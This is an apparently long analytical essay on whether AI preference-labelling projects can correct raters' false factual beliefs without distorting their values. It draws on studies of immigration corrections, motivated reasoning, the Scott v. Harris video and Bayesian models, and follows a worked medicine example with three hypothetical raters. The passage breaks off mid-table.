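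In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. Participants also reported a stronger intention to argue with other people who believed in conspiracies. An intention is closer to a preference than a belief is, but this result doesn't show whether their wider political preferences changed.

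Their method has an advantage over the other experiments because it starts from the reasons each person gives. A researcher who chooses one fact for everybody will often correct a belief that didn't matter much to the person who held it.

#### A study that doesn't test the effect

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that AI systems should at least not worsen the factual errors that shape people's preferences. In support, they cite an earlier study by Tran and colleagues, writing that correcting students' beliefs changed their educational preferences. This would be an example of a preference changing along with a belief, but the study was not an information experiment.

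*Why Do High Schoolers See Block-Based Coding as "Not Real"?* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports interviews with 17 high school students about tools for building programs by snapping blocks together. Some students thought blocks were for little children, or blamed the blocks when the real problem was a dull exercise. The researchers found that such beliefs can change when students see evidence against them, such as a professional app built with blocks. The interviews help explain where the beliefs come from, but the researchers didn't give the evidence to a random group of students and measure their preferences afterwards, so the study can't show how much correcting a belief would change students' preferences.

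### When only the belief moves

People who overestimate the number of immigrants in their country also tend to have more negative views of immigration. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over 11 years, that tested whether the overestimate causes the negative views. In a typical experiment, some participants read that, according to the Census Bureau, about 12 in every 100 people living in the United States were born abroad. The researchers presented this as a news story and asked participants whether they had heard it, to make it feel less like a correction.

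Sides reported in Good Authority that in one experiment the average estimate fell by 6 percentage points among people who read the correct figure, and by 11 among those whose own estimate the researchers explicitly corrected. But their attitudes didn't change in any consistent direction.

A 2016 draft of the paper by Hopkins and colleagues describes four of the surveys. Participants said whether the country should admit more or fewer legal immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot). The table compares people who received the correct figure with people who only guessed.

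| Survey | Difference in score for people who received the figure | p |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.24 higher (more restrictive) | 0.05 |
| 2008 | 0.29 lower (less restrictive) | 0.03 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | 0.23 higher | 0.04 |
| 2010, YouGov | 0.04 higher | not significant |

Taken alone, the 2006 survey might have suggested that corrections make people more hostile, and the 2008 survey would have suggested the opposite. Combining the two 2010 surveys gives a difference of 0.10 points, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.24. So if the figure made people less restrictive at all, the effect was small compared with the 0.58-point difference between strong Republicans and strong Democrats in the 2010 Knowledge Networks survey.

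Correcting larger errors didn't have a larger effect either. Hopkins and colleagues divided 671 participants into four groups by their guesses, from less than 10% to more than 35%, and the effect of the correction differed little between the groups. In another test, 470 people guessed what share of the population was in the country illegally. The average guess was 21%, about seven times the best estimate of 3%, and correcting it had no detectable effect on the policies they supported.

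*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Some participants read a journalist's fact-check of a misleading claim Donald Trump had made in his convention speech or a debate. Their factual beliefs became more accurate, even if they supported him, but their opinion of him did not measurably change.

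#### Why the preference might stay the same

The simplest explanation for a preference that survives correction is that the corrected belief never supported it. A voter can accept that a candidate was wrong about crime and still support him because of his tax policy. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that many people form their attitudes to immigration for other reasons, then give an estimate of the immigrant share of the population that fits those attitudes. Someone who says "30%" for this reason is expressing an opinion she already had, so correcting the number doesn't change her opinion.

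If this is right, correcting a more relevant fact should work better, and some evidence suggests it does. Grigorieff and colleagues analysed a large experiment in several countries and found that information about the number of immigrants wasn't enough to change views on policy. Their own package of information, which also described what immigrants are like, did change attitudes. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, told Americans how difficult it is to immigrate legally, and support for more open policies rose. They suggest that many earlier corrections failed because the facts weren't relevant to people's opinions.

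A false belief may support a preference until it is corrected, after which the person keeps the preference for a new reason. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare. Attitudes changed little, and the paper's subtitle refers to "shifting goalposts". Someone who had objected to the cost of welfare might accept the figures and start objecting to the effect on wages. Researchers could not distinguish this person from someone who had never cared about welfare unless they also asked for reasons before and after the correction.

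The correction may have been too small to matter. In an earlier survey by Citrin and Sides, Americans estimated the share of immigrants at 28% on average, when it was 12%. An 11-point drop from there would still leave a 5-point overestimate. Some participants may also have remembered the new figure just long enough to repeat it, without changing how they saw the country.

Finally, the question may have been too coarse to detect a change. Someone who wants immigrants to make up 5% of the population will ask for a decrease whether she thinks the current share is 28% or 12%. Preference labels have the same limitation. If a rater's score for a response falls from 6 points to 3, the chance that he chooses it falls only from over 99% to 95%, so he will probably give the same label even though he thinks much less of the response.

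### When neither moves

Participants as a whole did not reject the correction in any of these experiments. Researchers once worried that corrections would often strengthen false beliefs, after an influential 2010 paper by Nyhan and Reifler reported this backfire effect. Grigorieff and colleagues note that more recent studies suggest such effects may not be very common.

More commonly, people accept a general fact without applying it to themselves. The students in Wiswall and Zafar's study learned what graduates earn on average, but their plans depended on what they expected to earn themselves. A student who had overestimated the average by 30% lowered her own expected earnings by only about 2%. About a third of the students didn't change their estimated chances of graduating in any subject.

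This may have been reasonable, since the students had excellent test scores and knew things about their own abilities and prospects that can't be learned from a national average. Others may have ignored or distrusted the figures. Some people also resist a correction because they want the belief to be true.

Rater 1 could respond in the same way. He might accept that the medicine saves half a day on average but insist that it saves him three, because he recovered so quickly the last time he took it. The trials don't show that he is wrong about himself, although one quick recovery is weak evidence that he is right. If his task is to judge the response on behalf of other users, the average is what matters, and the project should make sure that he is judging for them rather than for himself.

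When a rater sees the evidence but neither his belief nor his preference changes, the experiment provides no information about his values. The method for inferring a value divides the change in his score by the change in his belief, and here both are zero. His unchanged label doesn't show that he is indifferent to time, because the project hasn't observed what he would choose if he believed the evidence.

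### What the patterns mean for a calculated label

To calculate rater 1's corrected label, the project replaced 3 days with half a day and assumed that his choice depended on the time saved. Imagine a third rater who also says that the medicine saves 3 days and chooses it 88% of the time. But he likes it because his mother gave it to him whenever he was ill. That comfort is worth 3 points to him, and the time saved is worth nothing. If he learned that the medicine saves only half a day, he would still choose it 88% of the time.

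Suppose that 40 of every 100 misinformed raters are like rater 1 and 60 are like rater 3. If they all accepted a correction, they would choose the medicine 68% of the time. A project that treated them all like rater 1 instead of asking them again would calculate 38%, which is further from the truth than the original 88%. Correcting every label this way would be less accurate than correcting none, even though every rater held a demonstrably false belief and the project had the right fact.

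Asking raters what they would choose if the medicine saved no time might identify people like rater 3 in advance. Without that question, the project needs other evidence that the belief affects the label. A strong association between belief and label across raters isn't enough, since a similar association in Wiswall and Zafar's study was about ten times as large as the effect of changing the belief.

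The project could instead correct a small random sample of the raters and ask them again. If it corrected 100 misinformed raters and re-asked another 100 without correcting them, it could estimate the effect on their choices to within about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would be about 3.5 points. The project could then adjust the average for the raters it didn't re-ask, but it wouldn't know which of them would change their minds. It would also need to repeat this for other kinds of belief. The immigration experiments gave different results for different facts about the same subject, so a result for recovery times might not apply to side effects.

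A rater's second answer, given after seeing the evidence, isn't always the corrected label. If he rejects the evidence, he still holds the false belief, so his second answer is no better than his first. If he accepts it but then decides that the medicine must prevent complications, the project has removed one unsupported belief and may have prompted another, which it would have to check before relying on his answer.

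## How does motivated reasoning mix values into stated beliefs?

A rater who hears that the medicine shortens the illness by only half a day, and immediately decides that it must prevent complications instead, may have wanted to take it all along. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people form or defend a belief because of what they want to conclude. A rater who reasons this way bases his factual answers partly on his values, so asking about facts and values separately no longer separates them.

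Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to be accurate use whatever ways of thinking seem most appropriate to the question, while those who want to reach a particular conclusion use the ones that seem most likely to lead there. This makes people more likely to reach the conclusion they want, but only as far as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

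### Three ways a wish can affect a stated belief

A person may search for evidence selectively. Someone who wants the medicine to work might remember the winter when he recovered quickly after taking it and forget the winter when he didn't. Each memory may be accurate, but together they give him the wrong average recovery time.

A rater may also examine unwelcome evidence more strictly. *Motivated Political Reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2022) describes a 2006 article by Taber and Lodge, who called this "motivated skepticism". People vigorously question arguments against their political views and accept agreeable ones uncritically. Similarly, a rater might ask who paid for a trial that found a benefit of half a day, but not who paid for the advertisement that promised three days.

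A rater may also state a belief he doesn't hold to support a side. If he thinks chatbots are too reluctant to recommend medicines, he might say "three days" while believing the answer is less than one. This changes only the belief he reports, so it isn't motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense. Selective search and strict scrutiny change the belief itself, often without the person noticing.

All three have a similar effect on what the project hears, which we can write as

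stated belief = evidence-based belief + *k* × strength of the wish

The evidence-based belief is what the rater would conclude from the evidence he has seen if he wanted only to be right. The number *k* is how far each point of wishing moves his answer. If Kunda is right that people need a reasonable justification, *k* should be close to zero when the evidence leaves no room for one. Few people could persuade themselves that a response recommends two tablets when they can see on the screen that it recommends one. How long an illness would have lasted without treatment is more open to doubt. The straight-line formula is a simplification, but it is enough to show what goes wrong.

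### A rater who wants to do something

Suppose we change rater 3, who took the medicine because his mother used to give it to him, so that he values a day at 1 point, like rater 1, and gives 2 further points to doing something rather than waiting. The evidence he has seen supports a benefit of half a day. But he thinks "I'd rather do something" is a weak reason to take a medicine, so he claims that the medicine saves 3 days. In the formula, *k* is 1.25 days per point, because 0.5 + 1.25 × 2 = 3.

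In *What Is Right Is Right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto describe a similar process they call "factualization", in which people build a factual-sounding justification for a moral evaluation. Rater 3's wish to act isn't a moral view, but he is doing much the same thing.

With the true figure of half a day, the medicine scores 0.5 − 1 + 2 = 1.5 for rater 3, and he chooses it 82% of the time. His corrected label is therefore still "take the medicine".

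A project could easily get this wrong. Suppose it has studied his choices between different medicines and correctly worked out that a day is worth 1 point to him and the side effects are worth −1. Each of those medicines also gets the 2 points for doing something, so those points cancel out and the project never discovers them. When he says he expects 3 days, the project calculates a score of 3 − 1 = 2, which fits his choice of the medicine. It then replaces 3 days with half a day, gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and changes his label to "wait".

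| | Stated days | Value of a day | Value of doing something | Score when labelling | Score with the true half day | Chooses the medicine, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Rater 3, if he believes what he says | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Rater 3, if he only says it | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |

All three rows would usually produce the same label and belief report, but the calculation is right for rater 1 and wrong for rater 3.

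### Why methods that assume independence fail

Motivated reasoning makes a rater's beliefs depend partly on what he wants. The simplest way to set the prior probabilities in a method like Gong and Zhang's is to treat beliefs and values as independent, so it relies on a false assumption.

Suppose 100 raters all value each day saved at 1 point and dislike the side effects equally. Thirty also give 2 points to doing something, and 24 of those 30 claim that the medicine saves 3 days. Only 14 of the other 70 claim this. So of the 38 people who claim 3 days, 24 (63%) also value doing something. A learner that assumed values and stated beliefs were independent would still put that share at 30%. It would predict that these 38 people would choose the medicine 51% of the time once their belief was corrected, but the right figure is 66%.

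Comparing raters with one another also goes wrong, as it seems to have done with Wiswall and Zafar's students. Suppose another rater values time and side effects as rater 3 does, but lacks his wish to do something and correctly reports half a day. That rater scores the medicine at −0.5. If rater 3 believes his own claim of 3 days, he scores it at 4. The learner attributes the 4.5 extra points to the 2.5 extra days and estimates that a day is worth 1.8 points. If rater 3 doesn't believe his claim, he scores the medicine at 1.5, and the learner estimates that a day is worth 0.8 points, even though the claim doesn't affect his score.

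Correcting the belief and asking again works better, provided that the rater believed what he said. If rater 3 was sincere and accepts the evidence, his belief falls by 2.5 days and his score drops from 4 points to 1.5. Dividing the change in score by the change in stated belief gives the right value of 1 point a day. But if he only claimed to believe 3 days and now admits to half a day, his score was already 1.5 and doesn't change. The same division then gives zero, and the project would conclude that he doesn't care how long he is ill.

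### One police chase, seen by 1,350 people

One of the best-known studies of values and factual perception grew out of a court case. In 2001 police in Georgia caught Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55. He fled, and after a chase of about nine miles Officer Timothy Scott rammed his car. The crash paralysed Harris, who sued. In 2007 eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices decided that the case did not need to go to a jury, because video from the police cars showed driving so dangerous that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's version. The Court put the video online. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the same video supported Harris.

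Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 American adults, along with a list of facts that neither side disputed. A survey several weeks earlier had measured each person's worldview, including whether they were "hierarchs", who are comfortable with clear ranks and authority, or "egalitarians", who aren't. After the video, people rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

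| Statement | Egalitarians | Hierarchs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 4.90 | 5.05 | 0.15 |
| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | 4.51 | 4.74 | 0.23 |
| The danger justified ending the chase in a way that risked Harris's life | 4.14 | 4.73 | 0.59 |
| The chase wasn't worth the danger to the public | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The gaps are smallest for the two most factual statements. When Kahan and colleagues held race, income, politics and other characteristics constant, this difference in worldview had no clear effect on how dangerous people thought Harris was to the public. The larger gaps concern whether the chase was "worth" the danger and whether it "justified" force, and people can disagree about those even if they see the same risk.

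Kahan and colleagues interpret the pattern differently. They think people disagreed most about whether the police had made the public safer overall because that question matters most to whether one trusts authority. People can lose friends or respect by accepting a view their own group rejects, so they have a reason to process information in ways that protect the group's view. This explanation is plausible, and whether a chase reduces risk is partly a factual question. But the statements combine that question with a value judgment, so we can't tell how much of the 0.68 gap came from beliefs.

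Some other groups differed more. Black participants averaged 4.42 on the danger to the public and 3.51 on whether force was justified, while white participants averaged 5.03 and 4.55. Kahan and colleagues expected a difference partly because Black Americans are more likely to have had bad experiences with the police, or to know people who have. Such experiences are evidence about how the police behave, so this gap need not involve motivated reasoning either.

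The researchers used a statistical model to predict how invented viewers with different combinations of characteristics would answer. "Ron" is a wealthy, conservative white businessman from Arizona with hierarchical and individualist views. "Linda" is a liberal Black social worker from Philadelphia with the opposite views. The model predicted that 93% of people like Ron and 67% of people like Linda would agree that Harris put the public at great risk, and that 87% and 36%, respectively, would agree that force was justified. But Ron and Linda differ on almost everything the survey measured. By one common measure, all the characteristics together explained only 4% to 14% of the variation in people's answers, so knowing a rater's background would do little to help predict what that rater saw.

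The study can't establish the direction of causation, because the researchers measured worldviews and couldn't assign them. Everyone watched the same footage, so the differences must come from the viewers. But viewers who already held different beliefs about the police could produce the same pattern without any motivated reasoning.

Overall, 74% of the viewers agreed that force was justified, but Kahan and colleagues criticize the Court for calling the other view unreasonable. Raters who compare videos of a self-driving car are in much the same position as those viewers, and a labelling project that treats a majority like that as the correct answer may be open to a similar criticism. Kahan and colleagues add that people are good at spotting motivated reasoning in others but not in themselves, which presumably applies to the staff who decide which raters are biased.

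### When a moral argument changes a factual belief

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, tested the direction of cause more directly. They started with surveys. In one, according to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, 1,567 visitors to a psychology website answered questions about capital punishment, forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and teaching teenagers to use condoms. The visitors rated from 1 to 7 how wrong each practice was, and whether it would be wrong even if it achieved its aims, then estimated its costs and benefits.

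People who thought a practice was wrong in itself also tended to think it didn't work. Those who considered condom education wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease were more likely to doubt that condoms prevent either, and to think that promoting condoms encourages teenagers to have sex. Few people seem to hold mixed views, such as that condom education works but is wrong, though these beliefs are consistent with each other.

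Liu and Ditto found the same pattern with an invented case, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing several people is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Compared with people who thought pushing him was acceptable, those who thought it was wrong considered it less likely to stop the trolley and expected the man to suffer more. Participants couldn't have read statistics about an invented case, so differences in knowledge are a less likely explanation here than for capital punishment.

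These associations could still arise because factual beliefs shape values. Someone might oppose the death penalty because she thinks it doesn't deter murder. The question of whether it would be wrong "even if" it worked is supposed to rule this out, but someone who is sure it doesn't work may find it hard to imagine that it does.

In their third study, Liu and Ditto therefore tried to change people's moral views without giving them new evidence. They measured participants' moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after each participant read an essay. The essay argued either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral, and didn't mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit.

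Each essay moved its readers' moral views in the intended direction, and their factual beliefs shifted to match. People who read the essay arguing that executions are immoral became more inclined to think that innocent people are executed and that the death penalty doesn't prevent crime. People who read the other essay shifted the opposite way.

This experiment is much better evidence than the surveys that values can change beliefs, because the essays contained no facts about effectiveness. But there are other possible explanations. An essay about the wrongness of executions might remind a reader of a real wrongful conviction and lead him to sincerely revise his estimate. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to fit together. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe the experiment in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, but they give only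 the direction of the shifts and not their size, so a labelling project can't use their account to estimate *k*.

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto also describe an experiment by Mark Alicke in which participants read about a young man who had a traffic accident while rushing home. They considered him more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them. The reason for his hurry had nothing obvious to do with how the accident happened. Raters judging whether a chatbot's answer would "cause" harm might be similarly influenced by whether they approve of the user.

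Both liberal and conservative raters may mix values into their factual beliefs. In the surveys, the link between moral and factual beliefs was somewhat stronger among conservatives, but liberals showed it too. *Key Insight*, the Cultural Cognition Project's commentary on the paper, quotes Liu and Ditto's caution about the "modest size" of the difference. Hiring better-informed raters may not help. *Key Insight* argues that people who are good at careful reasoning are also good at arranging doubtful evidence to suit themselves, and cites the project's own finding that cultural values influence beliefs about risk more strongly among people who understand more science.

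### How large the effect can be, and where it stops

To estimate how much values affect stated beliefs, Barron and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative American sample in January 2020 about six disputed subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. For each subject they wrote one factual statement, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans", and one value statement, such as "It is wrong to eat animals". One group only judged how likely the factual statements were to be true. A second group rated its agreement with the value statements before judging the factual ones.

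Barron and colleagues divided people by their politics, as they had planned in advance, and found that seeing the value statements had shifted the factual beliefs of those on the left and those on the right towards the beliefs typical of their own side. These shifts cancelled out, so people's average beliefs were almost identical whether or not they had seen the value statements. The shifts were nearly as large as the difference between left and right among people who hadn't seen the statements.

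The participants received no new information, so something they already had in mind must have changed their answers. The experiment reminded them of their values, and perhaps of the whole political argument, without changing those values. Some people may have remembered claims they had heard from their own party. Even so, a labelling form that asks raters what matters to them before asking for facts could change the facts they report. The project would miss this if it checked only the average.

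In two other conditions, people's stated beliefs did not change. In one, people knew they were about to be asked for a donation and could have saved money by reporting convenient beliefs. In the other, they knew another participant would see their answers before deciding whether to donate. The second result is some evidence that people don't readily misreport beliefs to support a cause. But they could influence only one stranger's donation of up to $3, and a rater who hopes to influence a chatbot used by millions may be more tempted to misreport.

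Barron and colleagues also cite work by Thaler, who found no evidence that people believe what they want to be true about cancer survival, infant mortality or other people's happiness. So wanting something to be true doesn't always bias what people believe. A rater with no personal stake in a medicine may describe its benefits accurately, even though he would like it to work.

Confidence is a poor guide to which beliefs motivated reasoning has affected. Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgments but no more accurate. Confidence was an especially poor sign of accuracy when the facts conflicted with a strongly moral belief. A project that kept only its raters' most confident answers, as Dandekar and colleagues did to remove inattentive ones, might keep many motivated beliefs.

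### Raters who judge AI outputs

In all of these experiments, members of the public answered questions about politics, crime or imaginary dilemmas. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that changed what raters wanted and measured the effect on their factual judgments of AI outputs.

The closest result comes from *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which annotators checked labels suggested by an AI system. Annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, which is the main reason the half that liked AI least was more accurate overall. The task was objective, so the difference is unlikely to come from annotators applying different standards.

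People who like AI may not want to find mistakes in its work, which would be motivated reasoning, or they may just expect it to be right and check less carefully. The researchers didn't assign people their attitudes, and over half of the annotators had not answered the questions about AI. The study also found a weak tendency to report fewer errors when this saved work. Wanting to finish sooner is also a motive, but it is unrelated to the answer being judged. Offering bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference.

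### A motivated belief can still need correcting

A motivated belief can still be a factual error, even if it expresses what the rater wants. The trials that disprove rater 1's claim that the medicine saves 3 days also disprove rater 3's, whatever rater 3's reason for making it. A motivated belief can also be true. Had the trials found that the medicine saves 3 days, rater 3 would have been right for a bad reason, and there would be nothing to correct.

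A motivated belief can also lead someone to act against his own values. Suppose a second medicine also saves half a day but has worse side effects, which lower rater 3's score for it by 3 points. He wants to do something, so he again persuades himself that it will save 3 days. He scores it at 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 and chooses it 88% of the time. If he used the true figure, he would score it at 0.5 − 3 + 2 = −0.5 and choose it only 38% of the time. He prefers acting to waiting, but not enough to accept those side effects for half a day.

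Even with the original medicine, correcting a belief he sincerely holds lowers his chance of choosing it from 98% to 82%. If he never believed the claim, only his belief report needs correcting, not his label. If the report is left uncorrected, a project that uses such reports to check a chatbot's accuracy could teach the chatbot to promise other users three days.

In each case the project should replace the number of days and keep the 2 points for doing something. Miske (2019) similarly notes that statistics might be irrelevant to people who support the death penalty for purely retributive reasons. Such a person could drop a false claim about deterrence and still support the death penalty.

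The project could also overcompensate. If it treated every claim of 3 days as a sign of a hidden wish to do something, it would add 2 points to rater 1's corrected score and get 1.5 instead of −0.5. But rater 1 has no such wish. He may have believed a misleading advertisement. His belief of 3 days comes entirely from evidence, while rater 3's evidence supports 0.5 days and a wish adds the other 2.5. Both raters report 3 days, so the project can't tell from the reports alone how much of each belief comes from a wish.

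## Can a labelling project tell a motivated belief from an honest mistake?

Suppose rater 1 believes the medicine saves 3 days because an advertisement convinced him, while rater 3 believes it because he wants it to be true. A project could not reliably tell them apart by showing both the trials that found half a day and seeing who resists, because people can also resist good evidence for honest reasons.

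Lilley and Wheaton (2024) explain that researchers can't easily demonstrate motivated reasoning without knowing how much a person should change their mind. It may be rational to discard information that is very different from what one already believes.

For example, suppose two raters both think there is an 80% chance that a health website is reliable. If it is reliable, it is always right, and otherwise it is right half the time. One rater has read many articles praising the medicine and is 95% sure that it saves more than a day. The other puts the chance at 50%. The website then reports that the medicine saves less than a day.

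| | Chance it saves more than a day, before | After | Chance the website is reliable, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read rater | 95% | 68% | 80% | 29% |
| Undecided rater | 50% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

Both raters have applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The well-read rater still looks biased, because he keeps most of his belief and decides that the website is probably unreliable. But he does so because he started with a different belief from the other rater, not because he wants the medicine to work.

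### Why watching people respond to evidence isn't enough

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows how general this problem is. Little models people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. For every such person, he finds a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person without that wish who would have exactly the same beliefs after seeing any evidence.

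In a simple example, an honest rater thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the medicine saves more than a day, a probability of 75%. A wishful rater has seen evidence that supports only even odds, but his wish always triples the odds the evidence supports, so he also says 75%. Both then see a trial whose result is four times as likely if the medicine saves less than a day. The honest rater's odds fall from 3 to 0.75. The wishful rater's evidence now supports odds of 0.25, which his wish triples to 0.75. Both say 43%, and a second trial like the first would take both to 16%. Their answers would keep matching however many trials the project showed them.

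Little concludes that comparing how people with different loyalties respond to information doesn't help detect motivated reasoning. Equally, a project can't rule out wishful thinking by rater 3 just because an honest explanation fits his answers. The proof applies to one way of modelling motives, which Little considers a natural one. To avoid this problem, a test has to do more than present evidence and record what people believe afterwards.

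### Reversing which side a fact favours

Researchers have often tried to vary the motive. A project could describe the same medical trial to all its raters, tell half of them that it found a benefit of 3 days and the rest that it found a benefit of half a day, and ask how well designed the trial was. Raters who want to take the medicine should rate the design higher when they are told the benefit was 3 days.

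Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call this design "outcome switching" and argue that it often can't establish motivated reasoning. Random assignment helps only if the switch affects people's answers solely through their motives, but reversing a result also changes how plausible it seems. The well-read rater's trust in the website fell to 29% when it reported less than a day and would have risen to 88% if it had reported more than a day, a gap of 59 percentage points that involves no motive.

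Tappin and colleagues make the same objection to experiments that attribute identical information either to a person's own party or to the opposing one. Someone who thinks her party usually supports good policies has an honest reason to take its endorsement seriously.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to check whether a belief is motivated. They showed Americans real ballot propositions, varied which party's supporters appeared to endorse them, and gave reasons for or against. People showed the familiar signs of bias. They found reasons more persuasive when the reasons matched their own party's endorsement, and that endorsement influenced their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did.

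But Little and Nunnari also varied whether people learned about the endorsement before or after reading the reasons. The order shouldn't affect the final view of someone who weighs all the information without bias. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have had more effect when it came first. It didn't, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order.

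In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari varied the person's side instead of the fact's by randomly assigning people to argue for or against a proposition. People assigned to argue for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. The difference was about 7% among those who learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% among those who knew it from the start. Knowing their side beforehand seems to have changed how people took in the information, although the order in which people learn things can also affect memory for reasons unrelated to motives.

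A labelling project could copy this by assigning each rater to defend response A or response B. Some raters would get their assignment before reading about the trials and others after. If the order made a large difference, that would be a reason not to ask raters to justify a verdict before they report their beliefs. The experiment wouldn't show whether rater 3 already had a motive, because the assignment gives every rater one.

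### Asking whether to trust news about one's own guess

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, removes the problem of different starting beliefs by fitting the evidence to each person. His test has three steps:

1. The person answers a factual question with a number that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is the median of their belief.
2. A message tells them that the right answer is greater than their guess, or that it is less. The message comes at random from "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong.
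3. The person states the chance that the message came from True News.

In one question, Thaler gave the US murder and manslaughter rate before Barack Obama took office, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Suppose someone guesses 50, meaning she thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 50 as below it. Neither message, "greater than 50" or "less than 50", then gives her any reason to trust or distrust its source. The undecided rater's trust in the health website stayed at 80% for the same reason. But if the person guessing wants Obama's record to look bad, she may find "greater than 50" more believable.

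Thaler paid people according to the accuracy of their guesses and their judgments of the source. Of the 1,300 people who finished the study, 987 passed his attention and comprehension checks, and 897 of those preferred one of the two main parties. On nine political topics, these people rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics taken separately. Their trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants a year later and confirmed the results.

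People also trusted the false messages about 6 points more than the true ones on political topics. A false message always points a person further from the truth, so if a wish caused the original error, the message fits that wish.

The test works only if the guess is the person's median. If people guess quickly and their more considered view is closer to their party's, they could honestly find the welcome message more likely. Thaler found that people spent about 15 seconds on the page whether the news was welcome or not. They didn't seem to think longer about good news, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. He also acknowledges that the test can't separate how strongly people want a conclusion from how easily a wish sways them. A project could use the test to show that raters' wishes affect their beliefs about the medicine, but not to calculate how many days to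 subtract.

A project that used the test on the medicine would have to tell some raters something false. It should show everyone the right answer at the end, as Thaler did, before they label anything else.

### Paying for accuracy

Some people state beliefs they don't hold. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues note that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, while Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. To find out whether people believed these answers or were only showing support for their party, the researchers paid them for correct answers. The gap between the parties shrank considerably.

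They also paid people for answering "don't know". Without that payment, someone who has no idea loses nothing by giving the answer that flatters her party. If a correct answer earned $1 and "don't know" earned 30 cents, she would earn more on average by answering "don't know" unless she thought the flattering answer had at least a 30% chance of being right.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested payments and on-screen appeals to be accurate in nationally representative surveys about the economy. Both significantly reduced the differences between the parties. The researchers suggest that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as requests for an opinion. An appeal costs almost nothing, and a project can use one even when nobody knows the right answer.

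Payment can expose pretence, but it can't distinguish an honest mistake from a belief that someone has talked himself into. If rater 3 has convinced himself that the medicine saves 3 days, he will expect to win the money by saying so, just as rater 1 will. A changed answer doesn't prove pretence either, because payment might lead rater 1 to think harder or look up the trials, in which case his first answer was careless but not dishonest.

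### Asking for the verdict if the belief were false

People may be more open to unwelcome information if they only have to suppose that it is true. Lilley and Wheaton compared how people changed their beliefs when the same kind of information was real and when it was hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their beliefs less in response to the real information, particularly when it was unfavourable.

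A project could tell half its raters that trials found a benefit of half a day, and ask the other half to suppose that trials had found this. If 50% chose the medicine after being told the fact but only 40% did after being asked to suppose it, some of the difference might come from motivated resistance. But raters who suppose the finding is true also set aside any honest doubt about its source. The comparison would be fairer if the project asked the second group to suppose that they had *read* about such trials on the same website, because both groups could then doubt the source equally.

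The supposition question in the sequence for the medicine example instead tests whether the belief supports the verdict, wherever the belief came from. If raters 1 and 3 predict their own choices correctly, they will give a 38% and an 82% chance, respectively, of choosing a medicine that saves half a day. But an answer of 82% isn't evidence of a motive, because a rater who made an honest mistake after seeing the advertisement, and who also gives 2 points to doing something, would give the same answer.

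The answer can also be a rationalisation. Rater 3 thinks that wanting to do something is a weak reason to take a medicine, so he may insist that he would wait if the medicine saved only half a day. The project would then mistake him for rater 1 and change his label to "wait". To check, it could later ask him to choose between waiting and a different treatment with a small, well-established benefit and similar side effects. If he keeps choosing treatment, his prediction about himself was probably wrong.

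### How the three raters would answer

The table shows what each rater would say if the tests worked as intended and the raters knew themselves well.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3, if he believes what he says | Rater 3, if he only says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
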